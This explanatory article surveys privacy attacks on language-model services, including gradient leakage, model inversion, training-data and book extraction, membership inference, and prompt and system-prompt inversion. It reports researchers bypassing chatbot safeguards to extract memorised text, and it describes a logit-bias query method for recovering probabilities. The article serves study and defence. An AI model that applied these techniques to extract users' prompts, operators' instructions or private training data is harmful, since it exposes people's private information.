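# Model inversion and gradient leakage attacks on language-model services

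## How a language-model service handles private data

Model inversion and gradient leakage are two ways of recovering private text from a machine-learning system. Model inversion reconstructs the data that went into a model from what the model outputs or contains. Gradient leakage reconstructs training examples from the numbers a training step produces. Both are relevant to language-model services, which let people use a language model over a network without holding the model themselves. Examples include a commercial chatbot and an assistant running on a mobile operator's equipment. Two related attacks, poisoning and adversarial perturbation, tamper with what a model learns or takes in, and can make a service fail or leak more private data.

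Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy in Large Language Models*, divide the private text that reaches such a service into training data, which a model may memorise and later repeat, and inference data, the queries users send, which providers typically log and keep for a time. This difference determines which attacks are possible. A service that only answers prompts computes no gradients. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* that a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the model's weights. Gradient leakage requires a deployment that trains on the private text and an attacker who can see the training updates. An ordinary chat session provides neither, but a provider that later trains on its chat logs turns inference data into training data.

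### From a sentence to an answer

When a user sends text, the service first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. Anyone with the vocabulary can convert these numbers back into the original text.

The model then uses each index to look up one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. The model adds information about position and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer returns one vector of length *d* per token, called a hidden state. Each layer also uses a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "for" also depends on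 "So long and thanks".

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and hidden states of 16,384 numbers each. Seventeen bits are enough to identify one token in that vocabulary, so a hidden state has plenty of room to encode the token's identity. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can recover it.

At the top of the stack the model turns the last hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores *u* into probabilities:

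p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The service picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The user receives the tokens it picked. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities (−0.82 for "all"). These give much more information than the chosen token because they describe the distribution itself, which depends on everything in the context.

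The context usually holds more than the user typed. Operators add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, before the user's text. The system prompt goes through the same steps as that text.

### From a training example to an updated model

In training, the correct next token is already there in the text. The loss measures how badly the model predicted it, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the training text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had it continued with "that", the loss would be about 2.5. The loss for a passage of *T* predictions is the average:

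L = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(correct token at t)

The gradient is the list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. For the four toy scores the calculation is short: take each probability and subtract 1 for the correct word. With "all" correct, the result is −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A procedure called backpropagation carries these values back through the layers to every weight in the model. The training program then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient,

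θ_new = θ_old − η g

where *g* is the gradient and *η* the step size. The score of "all" goes up and the other three go down.

If the correct word is instead "that", with the same model and context, the four numbers become 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and −0.92. The gradient depends on the private text, and gradient leakage exploits that dependence. In practice, a training program averages gradients over a batch of examples before each step, which obscures the contribution of any one example. A batch can contain millions of tokens (3.2 million for the largest GPT-3 model, according to Jurafsky and Martin) or, when a small organisation adapts a model to its own records, only a handful of documents.

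Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower data. This data tends to include an organisation's own files, and Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM in the Middle* that proprietary material from this stage can surface in a model's answers. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, alongside a weight matrix *W*, so that the model computes with *W + AB* in place of *W*. *A* and *B* share a small inner dimension, the rank *r*. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 268 million numbers and LoRA about 524,000.

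The pair of small matrices, called an adapter, takes little storage or bandwidth, and one server can keep many adapters for different customers on top of a single base model. An adapter's small size does not guarantee privacy. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that a well-configured LoRA performed the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, and it could fall behind even on small datasets if the training batches were large or the adapters covered only the attention layers. The experiments did not measure leakage, but an adapter with enough capacity to learn a dataset's content plausibly has enough to retain some of its sentences.

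### Four forms of deployment

The same computation can run on one machine or several, and data could leak wherever it passes from one party to another.

With a closed interface, the user sends text to a provider and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights, and its server processes the prompt unencrypted. The prompt also passes through parts of the system other than the model. Moia and colleagues write that such a system can include user interfaces, programming interfaces, databases and modules that process inputs and outputs. They note that a flaw in ChatGPT's open-source dependencies exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details, which required no attack on the model.

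In **split inference**, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) examines an arrangement in which those hidden states are the only information the server gets about the prompt, though it still sees the answer because it generates it. A variant in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the last layers on the user's side, so the server receives and returns only hidden states and never handles tokens.

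In federated fine-tuning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. In the LoRA version that *FedShield-LLM* (2025) builds on, a server sends the current adapter to selected participants, each trains it on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results into a new adapter for the next round. Participants send back a gradient or, more often, a model update, which is the total change after several local training steps. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) supports this design on the grounds that an update never contains more information about the user than the raw data does, and typically contains much less. It also notes that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee, and that an attacker may be able to infer a training example from the previous model and one user's update.

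Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the participants' updates, but it gives less protection against other participants. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a participant who compares successive global models can subtract its own contribution to get the combined update of everyone else. That combines nineteen updates if there are twenty participants, but if there are only two, it is the other participant's exact update.

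**Edge deployment.** A network operator places a copy of the model on computers close to users, to cut delay and traffic. *Pathway to Secure and Trustworthy ZSM for LLMs* (Khowaja, Khuwaja and colleagues, 2024) describes a central cloud that shares a model with an edge cloud, which either serves a cached copy or passes parameters on for local tuning. The central cloud does the heavy training. Edge machines and user devices freeze most of the model and train its final layers, or freeze all of it and train a small separate model on its embeddings. A machine computes gradients when it tunes the model locally, but not when it only answers prompts from a cached copy, and those gradients stay on the machine unless the design sends them elsewhere.

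The table assumes that the parties encrypt their connections and that nobody has broken into a machine.

| Deployment | Outside user | Eavesdropper | Server | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed interface | Answers to own prompts; sometimes log-probabilities | Size and timing of messages | Prompts, hidden states, answers, logs | Other customers get only their own answers |
| Split inference | Answers to own prompts; the layers on own device | Size and timing; hidden states if encryption fails | Hidden states of the prompt; the answer too, unless the last layers stay with the user | Other users get their own answers and the same first layers |
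| Federated fine-tuning | Answers of the finished model, or its weights if the group releases them | Size and timing; updates if encryption fails | Every participant's update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | The shared model in each round; by subtraction, the others' combined update |
| Edge model, cached or tuned | Answers; also weights, if the user's device holds a copy | Size and timing; model files or tuning data if encryption fails | Edge operator: prompts, answers, weights and local tuning data. Central cloud: whatever the edge sends back | Nearby users get answers from a model that may have learned from their neighbours' data |

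Some papers assume a stronger eavesdropper. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the messages between a participant and the server, and recover from them both the shared model and that participant's updated version. Working encryption on the link stops an outsider from reading these messages, but the server can still read them because it is the intended recipient.

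### What the attacker knows and does

Published attacks are hard to compare without two further facts about the attacker, one of which is their access to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a black-box attacker as one who can send queries and receive outputs but has little or no other knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. The white-box definition can't be meant literally when the attacker is trying to recover the training data. In privacy research, white-box access normally means having the model's weights.

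The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers, so it helps to check what access each paper's attacker has. Khowaja and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker doesn't know the architecture of the original pre-trained model, but the attacker can access the version fine-tuned for the task. A customer of a closed chatbot has considerably less access.

Attackers also differ in conduct. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") party follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the data it legitimately receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for instance by sending one participant a doctored model so that the participant's update reveals more. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) observes that in federated learning, an attacker's conduct and its role as server or participant determine which gradients, parameters and data it can reach or manipulate. Conduct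 and access vary independently. The server in Fan and Wang's study is honest-but-curious with white-box access, meaning that it changes nothing but knows the weights of the layers on the user's device. The cloud in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* lacks those layers and the embedding matrix, so it starts from a weaker position. An honest-but-curious server is also very hard to detect because, from outside, it behaves exactly like an honest one.

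### Scoring a recovery

Researchers judge an attack by comparing the recovered text with the original, and the result depends on which score they use. Exact match, the strictest, is 1 if the texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 ignores word order. It combines precision (P), the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original, with recall (R), the share of original tokens that the attacker recovered, as 2PR/(P + R). BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the recovered text that also occur in the original. It is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the recovered text is shorter than the original. ROUGE is a family of overlap scores developed to evaluate summaries. A common variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if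 other words come between them.

Take the message "Please tell Nadia that her biopsy result came back positive", count each word as one token, and score two guesses.

| Recovered text | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please tell Maria that her biopsy result came back positive | 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Nadia biopsy positive | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

Overlap scores count every word equally, so a guess that gets nine words out of ten but misses the one that identifies the patient can score far higher than a guess that identifies the patient but gets most other words wrong. Names are often harder to recover than common words, because grammar and context help an attacker fill in common words but seldom a surname. A moderate score therefore means little without a baseline showing what a fluent guess would score with no access to the leaked data.

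Fan and Wang report precision, recall and ROUGE-L for prompts recovered from hidden states, including some from a set of 7,321 medical consultations. Their lowest recall on that set is 92.1%, with a ROUGE-L of 0.91, for a small model called Falcon3-1B. The consultations average about 112 tokens, so at that recall the attack misses roughly nine tokens per message. This is a severe leak, but the average doesn't show whether the missing tokens are articles and prepositions or the patient's name and the drug. To find out, researchers would have to score names, dates and numbers separately.

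## Model inversion and the recovery of training text

The term "model inversion" comes from research on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. Medical researchers predict the dose with models fitted to patient records, and they often publish the model while keeping the records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether someone could run such a model backwards to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

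The attacker in their study has the model, the patient's stable dose, and background facts such as age, height, weight and race. The attacker also knows how common each genetic variant is and how large the model's errors usually are, since researchers tend to publish both. The attack fills in the missing variant with each possible value and runs each completed record through the model. It compares the predicted dose with the real one and uses the published error to calculate how likely a gap of that size is. It multiplies this likelihood by the variant's frequency and picks the variant with the largest product. If other facts are missing too, it tries every combination and adds up the products for each variant.

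Suppose that 30% of patients have variant A and 70% have variant B, and that a dose like this patient's has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Then:

P(A | dose) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Seeing the dose changes the attacker's best guess from B to A, although A will be wrong for about 37% of patients with this dose.

Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on a linear model trained on 2,644 patients. For a gene called VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time. The attack was right about 58% of the time, only about 5 points below a model trained directly to predict the gene. For a second gene, CYP2C9, about 75% of patients have the most common variant, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better than always guessing it. Inversion only works where the model's output depends enough on the hidden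 attribute. The method also treats the attributes as statistically independent, for lack of better information, and can do badly when they aren't.

### Faces and survey answers

Trying every value is hopeless when the unknown is a photograph with about 10,000 pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got around this with the confidence scores that many services return with their answers. A face-recognition model takes a picture and returns a confidence for each name. Their attack starts from a blank image, calculates how the confidence for the victim's name would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

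x_new = x_old − λ ∇c(x_old), where c(x) = 1 − confidence(name, x)

Here λ is the step size. The attacker computes the gradient ∇c with respect to the image, using the trained model, so this is not gradient leakage.

The models were trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. For the simplest of the three models, online workers who saw a reconstruction picked the right person from a line-up more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers were right about 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower for the two more complex networks, though still well above chance.

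The same paper also inverted decision trees that users had published on BigML, a machine-learning service. One was trained on a survey about steak that also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. BigML published the number of training respondents on each branch of the tree. An attack that used those counts wrongly identified none of the 332 respondents as having cheated, but it found only 21% of those who had admitted to it. On a larger survey of marital happiness, the attack again produced no false positives, but found under 1% of the people who had said they watched pornographic films. Without the branch counts, 14% of the people it identified in the first survey were false positives, as were 61% in the second.

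Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because always answering "no" is right 82% of the time on the larger survey, slightly more often than the attack is.

For several years the attack worked convincingly only on simple models. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) reported a high success rate on deep neural networks by adding a generative model. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, explain that the attacker first trains an image generator on public data, which restricts the search to realistic pictures. The recovered images look much better, but some of their detail may come from the public pictures rather than the victim.

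### One name for several attacks

The attacks in these studies recover different things. The warfarin attack infers one hidden fact about a patient the attacker already knows a good deal about. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) calls this "model inversion attribute inference". The face attack reconstructs a typical member of a class, which invades someone's privacy because each class was a single person. If the class were "patients with diabetes", the same method would produce a composite that identifies nobody. Many people now also use "model inversion" to mean recovering an actual record, such as a sentence from a training document. This meaning matters most for language models.

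Researchers disagree about which attacks count as model inversion. Vassilev and colleagues, in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, use the term only for attacks that reconstruct class representatives, and state that model inversion cannot directly recover the training data. They list attribute inference separately, so the warfarin attack that gave model inversion its name would not count. Fang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, include any method that recovers private information about the training data from a trained model. They also include attacks that recover users' prompts, which goes beyond their own definition because a prompt may never have been part of the training data.

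| Attack | What the attacker gets | Vassilev and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A hidden fact about a known person | Separate attack | Model inversion |
| Class reconstruction | A typical example of a class | Model inversion | Model inversion |
| Training-data extraction | Passages from the training data | Separate attack | Model inversion |
| Prompt inversion | Text supplied when the model is in use | Separate attack (prompt extraction) | Model inversion |
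| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Separate attack | Outside model inversion |
| Model stealing | The model's design or weights, or a working copy | Separate attack (model extraction) | Outside model inversion |

A claim that a service "resists model inversion" means little unless it specifies the attack, because a service could pass a test of class reconstruction and still output training documents word for word.

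Membership inference tests whether a candidate record was in a model's training data. One of the most widely used methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues, relies on the fact that training lowers the model's loss on the examples it uses. The attacker measures the loss on the candidate and concludes that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average for training examples. If that average is 2.0 and the loss on a patient's letter is 1.1, the attacker concludes that the model trained on the letter. A letter full of stock phrases might have a loss of 1.1 even if the model never trained on it. A later version of the attack sets a separate threshold for each record. Confirming that a record was in the training data recovers no text, but it can reveal sensitive information, for instance that a patient has a rare disease if all the training records came from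 people with that disease. Researchers have also tried membership inference on language models that manage networks.

Model stealing targets the provider's property. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used only queries to work out the hidden dimension of commercial language models and the layer that turns hidden states into scores. This doesn't directly expose anyone's text, but it can be a step towards doing so, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can run white-box attacks that a closed interface would prevent.

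### What counts as a recovery

The warfarin attack also works on people whose records were not in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on 853 such patients, and for VKORC1 it was only 3 points less accurate than on patients in the training data. The calculation above doesn't depend on whether the patient took part in the study. Most of the attack's success comes from the model having learned that people with certain genetic variants need different doses.

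Model inversion leaks training data to the extent that it is more accurate for people in the training data than for people outside it, though a correct guess about an outsider can still harm that person. This difference was small for the warfarin model but large for the survey trees. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained trees on half of the survey respondents, being in that half raised the attack's precision by as much as 70% and its recall by as much as 20%. A privacy test that includes only people from the training data cannot separate this leak from the accuracy the attack would also have on outsiders.

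If a model completes the first article of a country's constitution word for word, this technically counts as training-data extraction, because the text was in the training data and the model reproduced it. But the text is public, so nobody has lost any privacy, and the output doesn't reveal which of the many online copies the model learned from. Extraction rates measure only copying, so anyone using them to assess privacy loss must also check whether the copied text was private.

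If an attacker asks for a named person's phone number, a language model can make one up with the right length and area code. The made-up number recovers no training data, but it looks like a real leak, and it might belong to someone else. Vassilev and colleagues mention this problem in tests that asked models for private information in their context. Some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, but answers could assign the information to the wrong person. Researchers can check an output against the original record, but an outside attacker usually can't. That makes the answer less valuable to the attacker, but the number's real owner may still get calls.

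### Memorisation and early extraction attacks

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that specific passage. Extraction means getting the model to output it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses that text has to be in the weights before anyone can extract it, but that extraction will not recover everything the model has memorised. Memorisation may be partly unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to get close to the lowest possible error on new data.

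In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This works well on a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without starting from known passages. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, they prompted the model with many different openings, then used membership inference to pick out the outputs that probably came from the training data. Other researchers later found that a model prompted with the exact words that precede someone's details in a training document can complete the text with that person's email address, phone number or location.

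Chatbots were harder to test because their makers train them to answer requests, so they seldom just continue a passage. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of an early version of ChatGPT and got it to output training text, which showed that chat training had made the memorised text harder to reach but hadn't removed it. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the outputs with a collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

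### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether commercial services would reproduce much longer texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used the ordinary programming interfaces, without access to log-probabilities.

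Their procedure had two phases. They first gave the model a short piece from the start of a book, typically no more than a sentence or two, and asked for the rest. If the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the text they were looking for, they began the second phase, repeatedly asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied in the first phase, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

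They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appeared in long, closely matching passages in the right order. The scoring program finds runs of identical words, joins runs separated by at most two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words, so even a perfect quotation of 90 words would score zero if it were isolated.

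The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed in first phase | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most runs on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 was still about 3,200 words.

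Ahmed and colleagues didn't know exactly what the companies had trained on, so their case rests on the length of the matches. As a check, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained, and the first phase failed on every model. That is reassuring about the first phase, but the control never reached the second, so it didn't test the scoring of long outputs. A run on *A Game of Thrones* gives some evidence about that scoring. GPT-4.1 passed the first phase and then wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot, which the program scored at zero.

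The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the best single run. They warned against such comparisons. They chose mainly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had already memorised heavily, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for books in general. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors. When the researchers checked again on December 9, 2025, three months after notifying the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

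### When a match is not memorisation

Ahmed and colleagues used a strict definition of a match, and a looser one can change the result completely. Cooper, a co-author of the book study, argues this against another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned three models on novels, then tested them on other books. It gave each model detailed plot summaries of short excerpts, asked for each excerpt 100 times, and counted every run of five or more consecutive words that appeared anywhere in the book. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

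Cooper argues that five words are too few because fluent writers of English produce the same short phrases by coincidence. As a rough illustration, if an ordinary fluent model has a one-in-two chance of matching each next word of a passage, it would match five words in a row about once in 32 tries. With 100 tries per excerpt, such matches are almost certain. The chance of matching 50 words in a row would be about one in a quadrillion. This is why the field uses a minimum of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

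Plot summaries in the prompt increase the risk that a model's output will match a book it has never seen. In Cooper's example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". Cooper and colleagues removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this would not have removed the sentence, because its parts were scattered through the summary.

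Some of the paper's results support the objection. For 24 of the 243 pairs of book and model, the paper reported 20–51% coverage even though no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. In a control experiment, the authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of novels, and it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the control results as near-zero extraction, but the same score can't be negligible in a control and evidence elsewhere that a model has memorised a fifth of a book. They did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much of the score was coincidence.

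Cooper's own work relies on the standard Cooper is defending, but the objections concern reported figures and released code that others can check. The critique is limited to how much this experiment measured. Cooper accepts the longest passages in the paper, up to about 460 words, as real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text.

Privacy testers can easily make the same mistake. If their prompt includes a patient's name, diagnosis and drug, an output sentence that combines them is not evidence of what was in the training data.

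### Why extraction gives a lower bound

The amount of training text that researchers extract from a model is a lower bound on the amount it memorised, as long as the matches are not coincidences. A method that counts coincidental matches can overestimate the amount memorised, so its count is not a reliable lower bound.

A model can memorize much more training text than an attack extracts, because refusals can cut the output short. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the books they tested when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

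Random sampling is also less likely to reproduce long passages exactly. If a model picks each correct token with a probability of 0.99, it will produce a 50-token passage exactly about 60% of the time, but a 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 attempts. Researchers with the weights can find such passages using better search methods that aren't available to customers of a closed service, so a customer's failed attempt is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

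### From public books to private records

The book experiments show that commercial models can store very long texts and that an ordinary customer can sometimes extract them. They don't show how often this happens to private records. A famous novel has probably appeared in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a private letter may have appeared once. The attacker also needs some of the text to start from, and few people have the first line of a stranger's medical report, whereas anyone can look up the first line of *1984*. According to Vassilev and colleagues, extraction generally works better the more the attacker already knows, so former colleagues, relatives and others who have part of a document are more dangerous than strangers.

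The book study's method would understate the danger in another respect. It counts only passages with at least 100 matching words, so it would miss a leaked diagnosis or phone number, which takes only a few. Lowering the threshold to five words would bring back the coincidental matches that Cooper describes, so detecting short secrets requires a different test.

A developer can plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data and later check whether the model outputs them. Carlini and colleagues used canaries in their first work on extraction, before the GPT-2 attack. A canary can be as short and rare as a real account number, and if its digits are random, a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Outsiders can't add canaries to a commercial model's training data once the model is trained, but an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own files can add them before it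 starts, then test the finished model before any customer uses it.

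## Recovering a user's prompt from a service's outputs and traffic

A prompt can leak even if no model trains on it, because it affects the probabilities the model calculates, the words of the answer, and the size and timing of the messages that carry the answer. Prompt inversion infers the prompt from the model's outputs. Eavesdroppers and other customers can also learn about the prompt from traffic and delays, though they usually recover much less than the full text.

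The attacker's position determines whose prompt is at risk. A customer already knows their own prompt, so the natural target is the operator's system prompt. The service puts it in front of every request, so the customer can probe it as often as they like. Another user's prompt typically runs once, in a session the attacker doesn't control. To recover it, the attacker has to obtain the answer, watch the connection or share hardware with the victim.

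### Why probabilities reveal the prompt

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. They began with a small experiment in which they replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. They then compared the model's probabilities with and without the swap at points progressively further into the text. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon became almost identical, but the swap continued to shift those of thousands of unlikely tokens.

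These tiny probabilities hardly affect the next word, but an attacker can train a second model on them. The attacker runs the target model on a large collection of known prompts, records the next-word probabilities for each one, and trains an inverse model to produce the prompt from the probabilities. Morris and colleagues trained a T5 model with 222 million parameters on 2.33 million prompts. Their target, Llama 2 7B, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt gave them a list of 32,000 log-probabilities. They cut each list into 42 pieces and converted each piece into a vector that T5 could take as input in place of a word.

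On prompts held out from the same collection, the inverse model recovered 27% exactly and scored 59 for BLEU and 78 for token F1, both out of 100. Another inverse model, given a sampled answer instead of the probabilities, reached an F1 of 65 but recovered no prompt exactly.

Many of the mistakes were in names. A question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship came back as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program", and a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. An attacker would learn what kind of question the user asked but could easily get the person it mentioned wrong.

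The attack was also much weaker outside the conditions it was trained for. Exact recovery fell to 10.5% on a set of coding tasks and 6.3% on a set of conversations collected by Anthropic. When the researchers applied the same inverse model to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, F1 on the original collection fell from 78 to 55.

### Using more of the answer

That attack used the probabilities for only the first token of the answer. Each further token would have added another 32,000 numbers. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed that most of those numbers are redundant, so an attack can use more tokens without keeping them all.

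The model calculates all 32,000 scores from its last hidden state *h*, which in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. The score of token *i* is w_i · h, where w_i is a fixed list of weights for that token. Softmax then gives

log p_i = w_i · h − log Z

where *Z* is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is the same for every token, so subtracting the log-probability of a reference token *r* removes it:

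log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

Each difference is one linear equation in *h*, so 4,096 independent differences determine *h* and therefore all the other probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't solve for *h*. But the list of differences is *h* multiplied by an unknown fixed matrix, so it contains the same information, and an inverse model can learn to use it. Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum and chose them at random, because some tokens have nearly identical weights.

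For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older method would need 100,277 log-probabilities for a single step, while the compressed version would need about 4,600. An attacker could therefore cover 21 steps with fewer log-probabilities than the older method needs for one. The extra steps help because the model's output reflects different parts of the prompt at different steps. In one example, the inverse model could recover the word "afraid" only after the answer reached the word "fear".

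The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. It includes Output2prompt, a 2024 method by Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov that recovers prompts from the text of answers.

| Test prompts | Morris and colleagues (probabilities, one step) | Output2prompt (text) | Nazir and colleagues (probabilities, 64 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
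| Coding tasks | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Anthropic conversations | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Nazir and colleagues recovered roughly 2 to 3.5 times as many exact prompts as the best earlier method. The largest gain was on coding tasks, where they recovered 60% of prompts, compared with 17% for the text-based method. On these tasks, an inverse model trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of prompts from 16 steps of output and 57% from 32.

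The results for a newer target, Llama 3 Instruct, were lower, at 33% on the training collection and 5% on the conversations, using 32 steps. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes inversion harder. Their method also depends heavily on training against the model being attacked. An inverse model trained on Llama 2 and applied to Mistral 7B had an F1 of 38 on the training collection, against 61 for Output2prompt.

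### System messages

Most prompts in these tests were ordinary requests, but an outside customer would want the system prompt, which is much harder to recover. On two public collections of system prompts, Nazir and colleagues reached F1 scores of 38 and 34. Fine-tuning the inverse model on 50 examples from each collection raised these to 51 and 44. The BLEU score on the second collection was still only 16, so few of the recovered phrases matched the original wording.

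They attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing system messages. The length of system prompts probably contributes too, since they often set out a role, a tone and a list of rules. The 60% figure for coding tasks is a poor guide to how well a customer could copy an operator's instructions.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

An attacker needs thousands of log-probabilities per step, but commercial interfaces return far fewer. In 2023, Morris and colleagues described a well-known service that returned at most the top five. They got the rest through logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. The smallest increase that makes a token overtake the top-scoring one equals the gap between their scores, and an attacker can narrow it down with a series of queries. If each gap took 15 queries, measuring 4,600 tokens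 would take 69,000 queries for one step of the answer. An attacker could conceivably do this against a system prompt that stays the same for months, but not against a stranger's prompt that runs once.

In 2025, Nazir and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's interface offered both logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which together are enough for their attack. Some other commercial interfaces had deprecated logit bias by then. Providers can change these settings with any release, so operators need to check the interface of the model they use.

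Whether customers can bias the token scores matters more than how many log-probabilities an interface returns. An attacker who can use logit bias needs an interface that returns only one log-probability, but without it, even five leave the attacker thousands of probabilities short. Attackers can also estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but the unlikely tokens that hold much of the information almost never appear.

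### Inversion from text alone

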